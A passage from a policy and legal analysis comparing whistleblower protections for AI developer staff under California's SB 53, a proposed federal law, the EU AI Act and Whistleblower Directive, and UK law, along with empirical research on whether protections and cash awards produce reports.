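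A federal whistleblower law could make up for this loss. If Congress combined preemption with Grassley's text, the recruiters and contractors whom SB 53 leaves out would gain protection, and nobody would have to show a risk of 50 casualties. Employees whom SB 53 covers would lose the anonymous channel, the notice of their rights and the ban on contracts that prevent reports. They also could no longer report most of the violations they can report now, unless Congress gave developers new federal duties. Most workers would gain overall if the federal duties were as strong as California's, but would lose overall if Congress suspended the state duties without replacing them.

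Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. This argument is weaker for transparency duties, because California, New York and Illinois have copied one another so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine, which compared their laws, thinks they have created a national standard in practice. It is stronger for whistleblower protection, because the same evaluator must act in good faith in Illinois, have reasonable cause in California and, in many cases, raise the concern with the employer first in New York. But a federal minimum would give employees a rule they could rely on everywhere without reducing the protections they already have.

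Opponents of preemption doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it overrode. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. A safety group told Roll Call that the Obernolte and Trahan draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, whistleblowers were part of the coalition that fought an earlier attempt to put preemption into the defense bill, and House leaders abandoned that attempt in December 2025. The same month, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress to support Grassley's bill and oppose preemption.

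Illinois's law has a less drastic way to avoid duplication. The state's emergency agency can designate a federal standard that is at least as strict on incident reporting and also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses to follow that standard counts as complying with the Illinois act to the same extent. If it then breaches the standard, it also breaches the Illinois act, and an employee could report that in Illinois just like a breach of the state's own rules.

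## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Many people who test frontier models work in European cities such as London and Dublin, under contracts that usually put them outside American whistleblower law. In the European Union (EU), they can rely on a general whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The United Kingdom has an older law that also protects warnings about dangers to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule.

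### Article 87 and the date protection began

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on an existing law for detailed whistleblower rules. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to people who report infringements of the act. The directive already covered areas such as product safety, financial services and privacy.

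Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had come into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendments postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter most to employees of frontier developers, already apply.

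People who reported a breach of the AI Act before August 2026 have weaker protection. Pingen explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) that they had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law. That argument could still help someone whose employer punished them for reporting a breach in spring 2026.

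A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and an employee who sues a private company normally has to rely on that national law. National laws may lag behind, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. One reason is that the directive lists the EU laws it covers. Six later laws had amended the directive by the end of 2024, but the AI Act was not one of them. A country that copied the list into its own statute may therefore have to add the AI Act before its courts will clearly protect people who report a breach of it.

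### Whom the directive protects, and on what belief

The directive protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the directive's scope. As in California, people who make a reasonable mistake keep their protection. Under the directive's preamble, their motives are irrelevant, so an evaluator who dislikes the boss is still protected.

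The information can be a reasonable suspicion, and it can concern a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely to occur". This likelihood requirement applies to the breach, not to the harm that might follow. Suppose an evaluator thinks a company is about to release a model without the safeguards the AI Act requires, and puts the chance of a resulting mass-casualty attack at 2 percent. The evaluator can report the breach because it is almost certain, even though the attack is unlikely.

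SB 53 protects only employees with certain duties. The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including:

- employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers and trainees;
- shareholders and board members;
- people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- people who have left, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment.

The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and organizations that the whistleblower works for. This largely covers outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves unprotected. The directive's list of forbidden retaliation includes canceling a contract for goods or services, so a developer could not lawfully drop an evaluation organization because one of its staff had reported a breach. Many evaluators work without a paid contract, but the list only gives examples, and withdrawing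 access to a model could well count as retaliation too.

### Inside or outside, with deadlines

Under the directive, a person may report to the company first or go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage people to report to the company first if it can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but they can't make this a condition of protection.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months after that, explain what they have done or plan to do. SB 53 requires monthly updates, but only from large frontier developers and only for covered employees.

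Whistleblowers who report to a national authority under the directive have a right to a response, while callers to the California Attorney General's hotline do not. The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless this would risk revealing the person's identity, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It must later tell the person the final result of any investigation.

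The authority needs the person's explicit consent to reveal their identity to anyone other than the staff who handle reports, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. The same rule covers any detail from which others could deduce the person's identity, such as a test log that only two evaluators have seen. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but people who report anonymously and are later identified keep their protection.

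### When a whistleblower may go public

Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who take their information to the press or publish it themselves. They may do so if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the deadline. They may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage;
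- reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

This is close to what the Right to Warn letter asked AI companies to accept in 2024. The directive's deadlines make clear when the official route has failed. But a three-month deadline is useless to an evaluator whose company plans to release a model next week. That evaluator would have to rely on the imminent danger provision, and would need grounds to believe both that the release breaches a rule and that the danger is serious enough. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, many countries have also added restrictions that make public disclosure a last resort.

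### The employer has to explain

In court, the whistleblower has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

Under the EU directive, if an evaluator reports a dangerous result in March and the company lays them off in April, the company must justify the layoff without the evaluator having to prove that the report led to it. In California, the evaluator must first prove that the report contributed to the decision. California then holds the company to a stricter standard, requiring clear and convincing evidence, while the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law.

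Under the directive, people are also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An evaluator who hands over the relevant test results should be protected, but one who copies the company's entire research archive probably isn't. No contract, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute, can waive or limit these rights. Countries must penalize companies that obstruct reports or retaliate, and people who knowingly report false information.

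### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI called it the first whistleblowing channel in the world dedicated to AI. AIWI disclosed that it had advised on the channel's policies, so it is not an entirely independent source.

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, can use the tool, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This includes employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool accepts reports of possible violations of the AI Act and of "harmful practices", a looser category that includes practices that could affect health, safety or public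 trust, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

People can report without giving their names, then follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions anonymously through a secure inbox. According to AIWI, when the tool opened, three staff members received all the reports and needed the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen). If another authority is responsible, the office can direct the person to it. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool.

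The choice of form matters for an employee because the AI Office also runs two complaint channels, one for the general public and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. Both require the complainant's name (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Attorney General has no comparable power over a model that is dangerous but legal. But the office may be slow to use its powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses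 possible problems with the company. An evaluator who reports a release planned for the following week may not know before the release whether the office thinks it has jurisdiction.

### Dangers that break no European rule

The directive protects reports of breaches but has no separate provision for reports of dangers. This is in principle the same gap that the Right to Warn signatories complained about, but in practice it is narrower for frontier AI than it was in California before SB 53, because the AI Act requires developers to address the danger itself.

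Developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control among its examples. A company has arguably failed to mitigate such a risk if it knows that its model gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen and releases it with only a token filter. An evaluator can report this as a breach without proving that 50 people might die. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, so the EU duty probably also covers some models that SB 53's developer threshold excludes.

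The directive's definition of a breach also helps employees because it includes conduct that is formally lawful but defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. For example, a company might split its safety tests so that no single result reaches the level at which its own procedures require a safeguard. Even if no article forbids this, an employee could argue that it defeats the purpose of requiring the tests.

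The AI Act does not cover models used exclusively for military purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An engineer who fears that an experimental model will escape from a laboratory may therefore struggle to identify a breach. So may an engineer who thinks the remaining risk is too high even though the company has taken every reasonable precaution.

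Member states may protect more than the directive requires, and some do. Ireland's law covers danger to the health or safety of any individual, much as the British one does, and France's covers threats to the general interest. An engineer in Dublin, where several American developers have offices, may therefore be protected for a warning that the directive's minimum would not cover.

### Staff employed in the United States

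The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Protection from retaliation is narrower because it depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. The act can therefore bind a company in San Francisco without protecting most of its staff when they report a violation.

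An engineer there may still use the AI Office's tool. AIWI suggests that the tool's confidentiality and the office's specialist staff could make this worthwhile, and notes that the SEC gave 20 percent of its 2021 whistleblower awards to people outside the United States. The comparison is limited because the AI Office pays no awards.

If the company identifies the engineer, California law is unlikely to help. The AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority, so SB 53 doesn't protect a report to it. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules, not European ones. If the facts also suggest a breach of SB 53, the engineer would be wise to report that to California's Attorney General at the same time. A listed company's employee who thinks investors have been misled could also report to the SEC, but must do so separately, because a report to Brussels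 doesn't count.

### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. British workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The rules protect a worker who discloses information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual", even if the danger is lawful and threatens only one person.

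The leading case on belief is *Babula v. Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, a lecturer, reported another lecturer to the authorities for allegedly making remarks to students that Babula believed were incitement to racial hatred. The remarks could at most have amounted to incitement to religious hatred, which was not yet a crime. The Court of Appeal held that this did not defeat his claim, because a belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, including about whether an offense exists. The California court reached much the same result 18 years later for the forklift driver in *Contreras*.

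The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes about a worker's own contract. A warning that a model could help someone start an epidemic would pass it easily.

At the same time, Parliament stopped requiring good faith. Courts had interpreted good faith as requiring a proper motive as well as honesty. In *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an employee lost her case even though she believed her allegations, because she had made them mainly out of hostility to her manager. Bad faith can now reduce a worker's compensation by up to 25 percent, but it no longer removes the protection. British experience supports the concern that a good-faith test can hurt the workers whom whistleblower law is meant to protect.

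The word "likely" could make it harder for AI researchers to qualify for protection. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted it as more probable than not, and *Babula* did not overturn that interpretation. A developer would argue that a 2 percent chance of an attack is far below that threshold. The researcher could answer that the statute requires only that people are likely to be *endangered*, not that they are likely to be hurt, and that releasing the model would endanger them at once. This is the better reading, since a factory with a one in fifty chance of exploding each year plainly endangers its neighbors, but a tribunal might not adopt it.

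British law protects "workers", which includes agency staff and some contractors but usually not volunteers or the genuinely self-employed. It voids any agreement to the extent that the agreement would prevent a protected disclosure. Compensation for a dismissed whistleblower has no upper limit. But private employers have no general duty to run a reporting channel, and a dismissed worker has only seven days to apply for an order continuing the contract until the hearing.

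### Prescribed persons and the AI Security Institute

The British rules become stricter the further a disclosure goes from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. Outside the company, the conditions are easiest to meet when the worker reports to a "prescribed person", a body or official on a government list. The worker must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the prescribed person's remit and that the information is substantially true.

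The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to be a prescribed person, and neither does any other body dedicated to AI. AISI would otherwise be the obvious place to report a dangerous model, because it tests frontier models and has specialists in biology and computer security. It describes itself as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government added several bodies to the list of prescribed persons on 2 June 2026, according to the update history of *Whistleblowing*, but there is no sign that AISI was among them. A researcher should still check the current list before reporting.

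Existing regulators cover parts of the subject. In the list as it stood in November 2025, also published as *Whistleblowing*, the Information Commissioner takes concerns about personal data and Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes concerns about online services. For a dangerous model, the best match is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose entry includes risks to the public from "the activities of persons at work". Building and releasing a model is work, so a researcher could reasonably believe the danger falls within this entry. The HSE also regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and its specialists would understand the biological half of the report. The researcher could also report to a Member of Parliament.

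A report to AISI must meet the conditions for a wider disclosure, just as a report to a newspaper must. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or have reason to fear retaliation or, if no prescribed person covers the matter, the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the problem is "exceptionally serious", though the disclosure must still be reasonable. A tribunal would consider who received the information and would surely find it more reasonable to tell a government institute about a pathogen than a journalist, but the researcher can't be certain of this beforehand.

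Ministers could remove the doubt without a new act of Parliament. On 28 April 2026 they signed an order changing the list of prescribed persons, and it took effect five weeks later, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). The order added the regulator of private security firms, among other bodies, as the Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) announced.

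There is a case against doing the same for AISI. An older government guide, *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, explains that prescribed persons usually have authority over their sector. AISI has no such authority. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and might share less if it also collected complaints from their staff. However, the list already includes a children's charity, the NSPCC, so a body does not have to be a conventional regulator to be useful on it. AISI could also keep reports away from the teams that test models.

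The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit subject of protected disclosures but made few other changes to whistleblowing law. Campaigners have long called for an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards and support people who report. Several backbench bills proposed one, but none had become law by the end of 2025.

### A London researcher under three laws

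Suppose a biosecurity researcher works in the London office of a San Francisco developer, under an English contract. The company is about to release a model worldwide. The researcher's tests suggest the model gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen that could infect thousands. The company's published framework permits the release, and no British law clearly forbids it.

British law protects the researcher for telling a manager, and probably for telling the HSE. SB 53 almost certainly does not apply to an English contract, and neither does the directive. The table compares this researcher with two colleagues with the same job and evidence, one in an EU country that has adopted only the directive's minimum requirements and one in San Francisco.

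| What the researcher does | London | EU country | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager | Protected | Protected if there are grounds to suspect a breach, such as inadequate mitigation | Protected |
| Reports to an authority | Probably protected at the HSE | Protected at the AI Office on the same condition | Protected at the Attorney General's office |
| Reports to AISI | Protected only as a wider disclosure | Doubtful | Not protected |
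| Goes to a newspaper before telling anyone else | Protected only if the wider conditions are met or the danger is exceptionally serious, and if it is reasonable | Protected if there are also grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger | Not protected |

The San Francisco researcher has the clearest right to report a lawful danger to the government, but only because this danger is catastrophic and testing for it is part of the researcher's job. The London researcher's protection doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic or testing for it to be part of the job.

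British law can also protect disclosures about the breach of a legal obligation in another country. If the London researcher discovered that the company had hidden an incident from California's Office of Emergency Services, telling a manager would be a protected disclosure in Britain, although SB 53 would not protect the researcher. Telling a manager about a breach of the AI Act would also be protected. The researcher could report that breach to the AI Office through its anonymous tool, but the office is not a prescribed person, so British law would protect the report only as a wider disclosure. That protection would be easier to claim if the researcher had first told a manager or the HSE.

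## Evidence on whether protections and channels produce reports

Legislators pass whistleblower laws expecting more people to report problems if they have less to lose. This is hard to test because researchers can't count the people who noticed a problem and kept quiet. California has also not yet published its first summary of reports under SB 53. The best evidence comes from older laws, and most of it concerns fraud.

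### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries to advise governments that might set up a whistleblower office for AI. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to record each person's job, motives and treatment, and gave a range where information was missing.

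At least 26 of the 30 people seemed to have a moral motive, and at least ten bore a grudge. At least eight had a financial motive, although only four used a procedure that could have paid them. A law that protected only people with pure motives would therefore have excluded many of them. At least 43 percent had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. SB 53 addresses the fear of retaliation, but it does little to assure employees that someone will act, since the Attorney General doesn't have to reply to a report or investigate it.

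The fear was justified, since between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it.

All 30 whistleblowers got their information out, and all became well known. Beri and Baker point out that it is hard to tell what makes someone report without comparing these cases with failed attempts and people who stayed silent. Fame particularly distorts the figures on anonymity, because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those were later exposed.

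Beri and Baker recommend a body that would advise employees, including on whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. They do not test whether advice leads to more reports. They infer the need for such a body from the distress they saw in many cases, and from *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), which found that 13 of 26 whistleblowers had stress-related health problems. The body would be especially useful in California, where an evaluator who only asks a company lawyer whether something is legal may not be protected. A written opinion that the evaluator had good grounds could help to show that the belief was reasonable.

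### Whether banning retaliation is enough

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. Someone other than the company's management or board did so in 152 cases. Employees revealed 17 percent of these, more than any other group, while auditors revealed about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Unlike outsiders, employees come across evidence in their ordinary work without having to look for it.

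Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in the middle of this period, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its whistleblower protection had any effect. But their data cover only about two years under the law, and employees revealed only 27 of the frauds, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The law may also have protected too few employees to persuade others to report. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, analyzed more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5 percent of those they took to an administrative judge. These figures exclude settlements, which may have helped other employees. Moberly blamed narrow readings of the law, which its drafters had also criticized, and found that OSHA's investigators had often misapplied a burden of proof meant to favor employees.

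The findings of Dyck and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against protection in general, because they come from years when employees who invoked the law nearly always lost. They are a better reason not to rely on a statute's wording. SB 53 has much the same burdens of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, and employees will learn how much these help them only when courts apply them.

### Companies that receive more reports

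*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal channels. It uses data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, supplied by a company that runs such channels. Firms whose employees reported more had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) is the two authors' summary of an earlier version of the study. In that version, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the channel was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. They found no sign that heavier use led to more reports to regulators.

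They read this as evidence that reports help managers deal with problems early. That is plausible, but it may instead be that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The same research found that firms with weaker governance used their channels less. Either way, a lack of reports is little evidence that a developer has few problems. The Legislature should be equally cautious with the Attorney General's first yearly summary, because a low number of reports could mean that there are few dangers or that employees do not trust the hotline.

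Staff surveys could help tell these apart, but the few remarks published from AIWI's survey of insiders are not enough. A more useful survey would ask every covered employee whether they know they are covered, whether they could name someone outside the company who can receive a report, and whether they expect the company would find out who wrote an anonymous report. Developers could easily run one, since SB 53 already requires them to notify these employees of their rights.

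### What cash awards add

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such suits are most common in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare but only 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. But healthcare differs from other industries in ways they could not measure, which may include how strongly its staff feel about harm to patients.

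*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money by comparing changes in regions where expected rewards rose with changes elsewhere. A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its region, and three rulings, made at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. The study used more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and found that whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits where the rewards had risen. The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem inside the company did not fall, although employers often predict that it will.

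Seven extra lawsuits per hundred is a modest increase, but the changes were to a scheme that was already generous. Introducing awards where none exist could have a larger effect.

Awards also compensate whistleblowers for the income they lose by reporting. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar employees at the same firms and estimated that the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower over the following decade, or up to $6,500 a year. The expected award was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. The true loss may be larger, because the study inferred income from the neighborhoods where people lived, and someone who takes a pay cut doesn't necessarily move.

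The same $140,000 award would cover an AI engineer's lost pay for a much shorter time. An 8.6 percent loss would cost the median engineer at Anthropic, who earns about $557,000 a year, nearly $48,000 annually, so the award would cover less than three years of it.

### How the SEC pays

The SEC's program pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects. Whistleblowers therefore receive nothing if the government doesn't collect any money. This happened that year to one person whose information had saved investigators a great deal of time.

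The SEC can pay a higher percentage to someone who also reported internally and a lower one to someone who took part in the misconduct or waited too long. It reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator who waited for the results of a larger trial would have stronger evidence but might receive a smaller award.

The SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people by September 2023, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Yearly totals have varied widely since then, with over $255 million awarded in fiscal year 2024, as National Law Review reports, and just over $60 million in 2025. In the year that ended in September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

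Future awards depend on how many cases the SEC brings and how much it recovers. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the agency's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026 and its monetary relief fell to about $1.1 billion.

SB 53 offers no awards to whistleblowers, but an employee of an AI developer can already earn one from the SEC by revealing that the company misled investors about safety in violation of securities law.

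### Awards when there is no fine

Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive a percentage of the sanction, preferably a higher one than the SEC pays, because the whistleblowers may be giving up very lucrative careers. The table shows what whistleblowers would receive if legislators applied the SEC's percentages to existing AI laws, none of which provides for awards.

| What the employee reports | Largest fine | Award at 10 percent | Award at 30 percent |
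|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53's transparency duties | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| A violation of the EU's AI Act by a developer with a yearly turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million |
| A danger that breaks no law | None | Nothing | Nothing |

Under SB 53, even the maximum award would be little more than half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, a whistleblower who reported a single violation would receive nothing, because the largest possible fine is exactly $1 million and the SEC requires more than that.

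For a danger that breaks no law, a legislature would need a different basis for payment. It could pay a fixed sum from a public fund, but it would have to decide which warnings qualify. If an evaluator warns the state about a model that helps novices with a pathogen, the company adds a better filter, and no attack happens, nobody can prove that the warning prevented one. The state could instead pay once its own specialists had repeated the test and confirmed the result, which would reward accurate information without requiring a disaster. But it would need laboratories, access to the model and qualified staff, and a large payment might tempt employees to exaggerate dangers that are difficult to check.

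Covering a whistleblower's losses would be safer than offering a reward, because nobody would get rich from an alarming report. A fund could pay for a lawyer and replace part of the salary of anyone who loses a job after making a report that officials consider well founded. Most of the people Beri and Baker studied seem to have wanted to do the right thing anyway. The fund would do less to persuade someone who knows about a danger but isn't morally troubled by it.

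### Weak reports and leaked secrets

The evidence on awards mostly contradicts companies' objection that protection and awards encourage weak reports. Dey and colleagues found that where awards rose, the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case and joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlement. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been worthless, officials would more likely have dismissed them quickly.

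Dyck and colleagues also found proportionally fewer frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries. But these were suits by shareholders, not reports by employees, so the finding provides little evidence about whether whistleblowers were right.

A few people can still create a lot of work for the SEC. Two people sent more than half of its tips in 2024 and some 12,000 of about 27,000 in fiscal year 2025. The SEC barred five people from the program that year for repeatedly filing frivolous claims for awards. The small number of awards is not a good measure of the quality of the other 15,000 or so tips, because a correct tip earns nothing unless it leads to a large sanction.

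A laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020) gives the objection more support. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider had participants play employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could easily gain protection by claiming to believe their employer had broken the law, they made more true reports but also more false ones, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Requiring evidence reduced the problem. This result favors California's reasonable cause test over a pure good-faith test, though players in a laboratory do not risk their careers by reporting.

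None of these studies measures leaks of trade secrets. The False Claims Act limits this risk by keeping a lawsuit sealed while the Justice Department investigates, so officials get the information long before competitors can read it. The cases Beri and Baker collected suggest that ignoring reports is also risky, because whistleblowers tended to turn to more distant recipients over time. An employee who gets an answer from the Attorney General has less reason to try a journalist. But famous cases probably make going to the press look more common than it is.

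### From past fraud to future harm

Employees often learn of problems before outsiders do, and of the findings from fraud, this one carries over best to AI. If anything, it applies more strongly to an unreleased model, which customers, journalists and investors cannot examine. Fear of retaliation should carry over too, since it doesn't depend on the report's subject.

The evidence on accuracy is harder to apply. Investigators can check an allegation of fraud against invoices and bank records, and researchers can treat a settlement as a rough sign that the allegation had merit. A warning that a model might help someone cause an epidemic is about something that hasn't happened. If the company releases the model and no epidemic follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the danger may have been real but improbable. Researchers could instead check whether other specialists who saw the same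 evidence thought the warning reasonable, which is close to the question a court would decide under SB 53.

A quick response also matters more for warnings about AI releases. In 80 percent of the cases Beri and Baker studied, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where the end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. An investigator who takes a year to respond can still stop a fraud like that. The same delay would make a warning about next week's release useless, even if the law had encouraged many employees to report.

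*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as one of the simplest ways to check whether developers follow rules, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run involves many people, so at least one of them may be willing to report a violation. But only two or three evaluators, all with shares in the company, may know about a dangerous test result.
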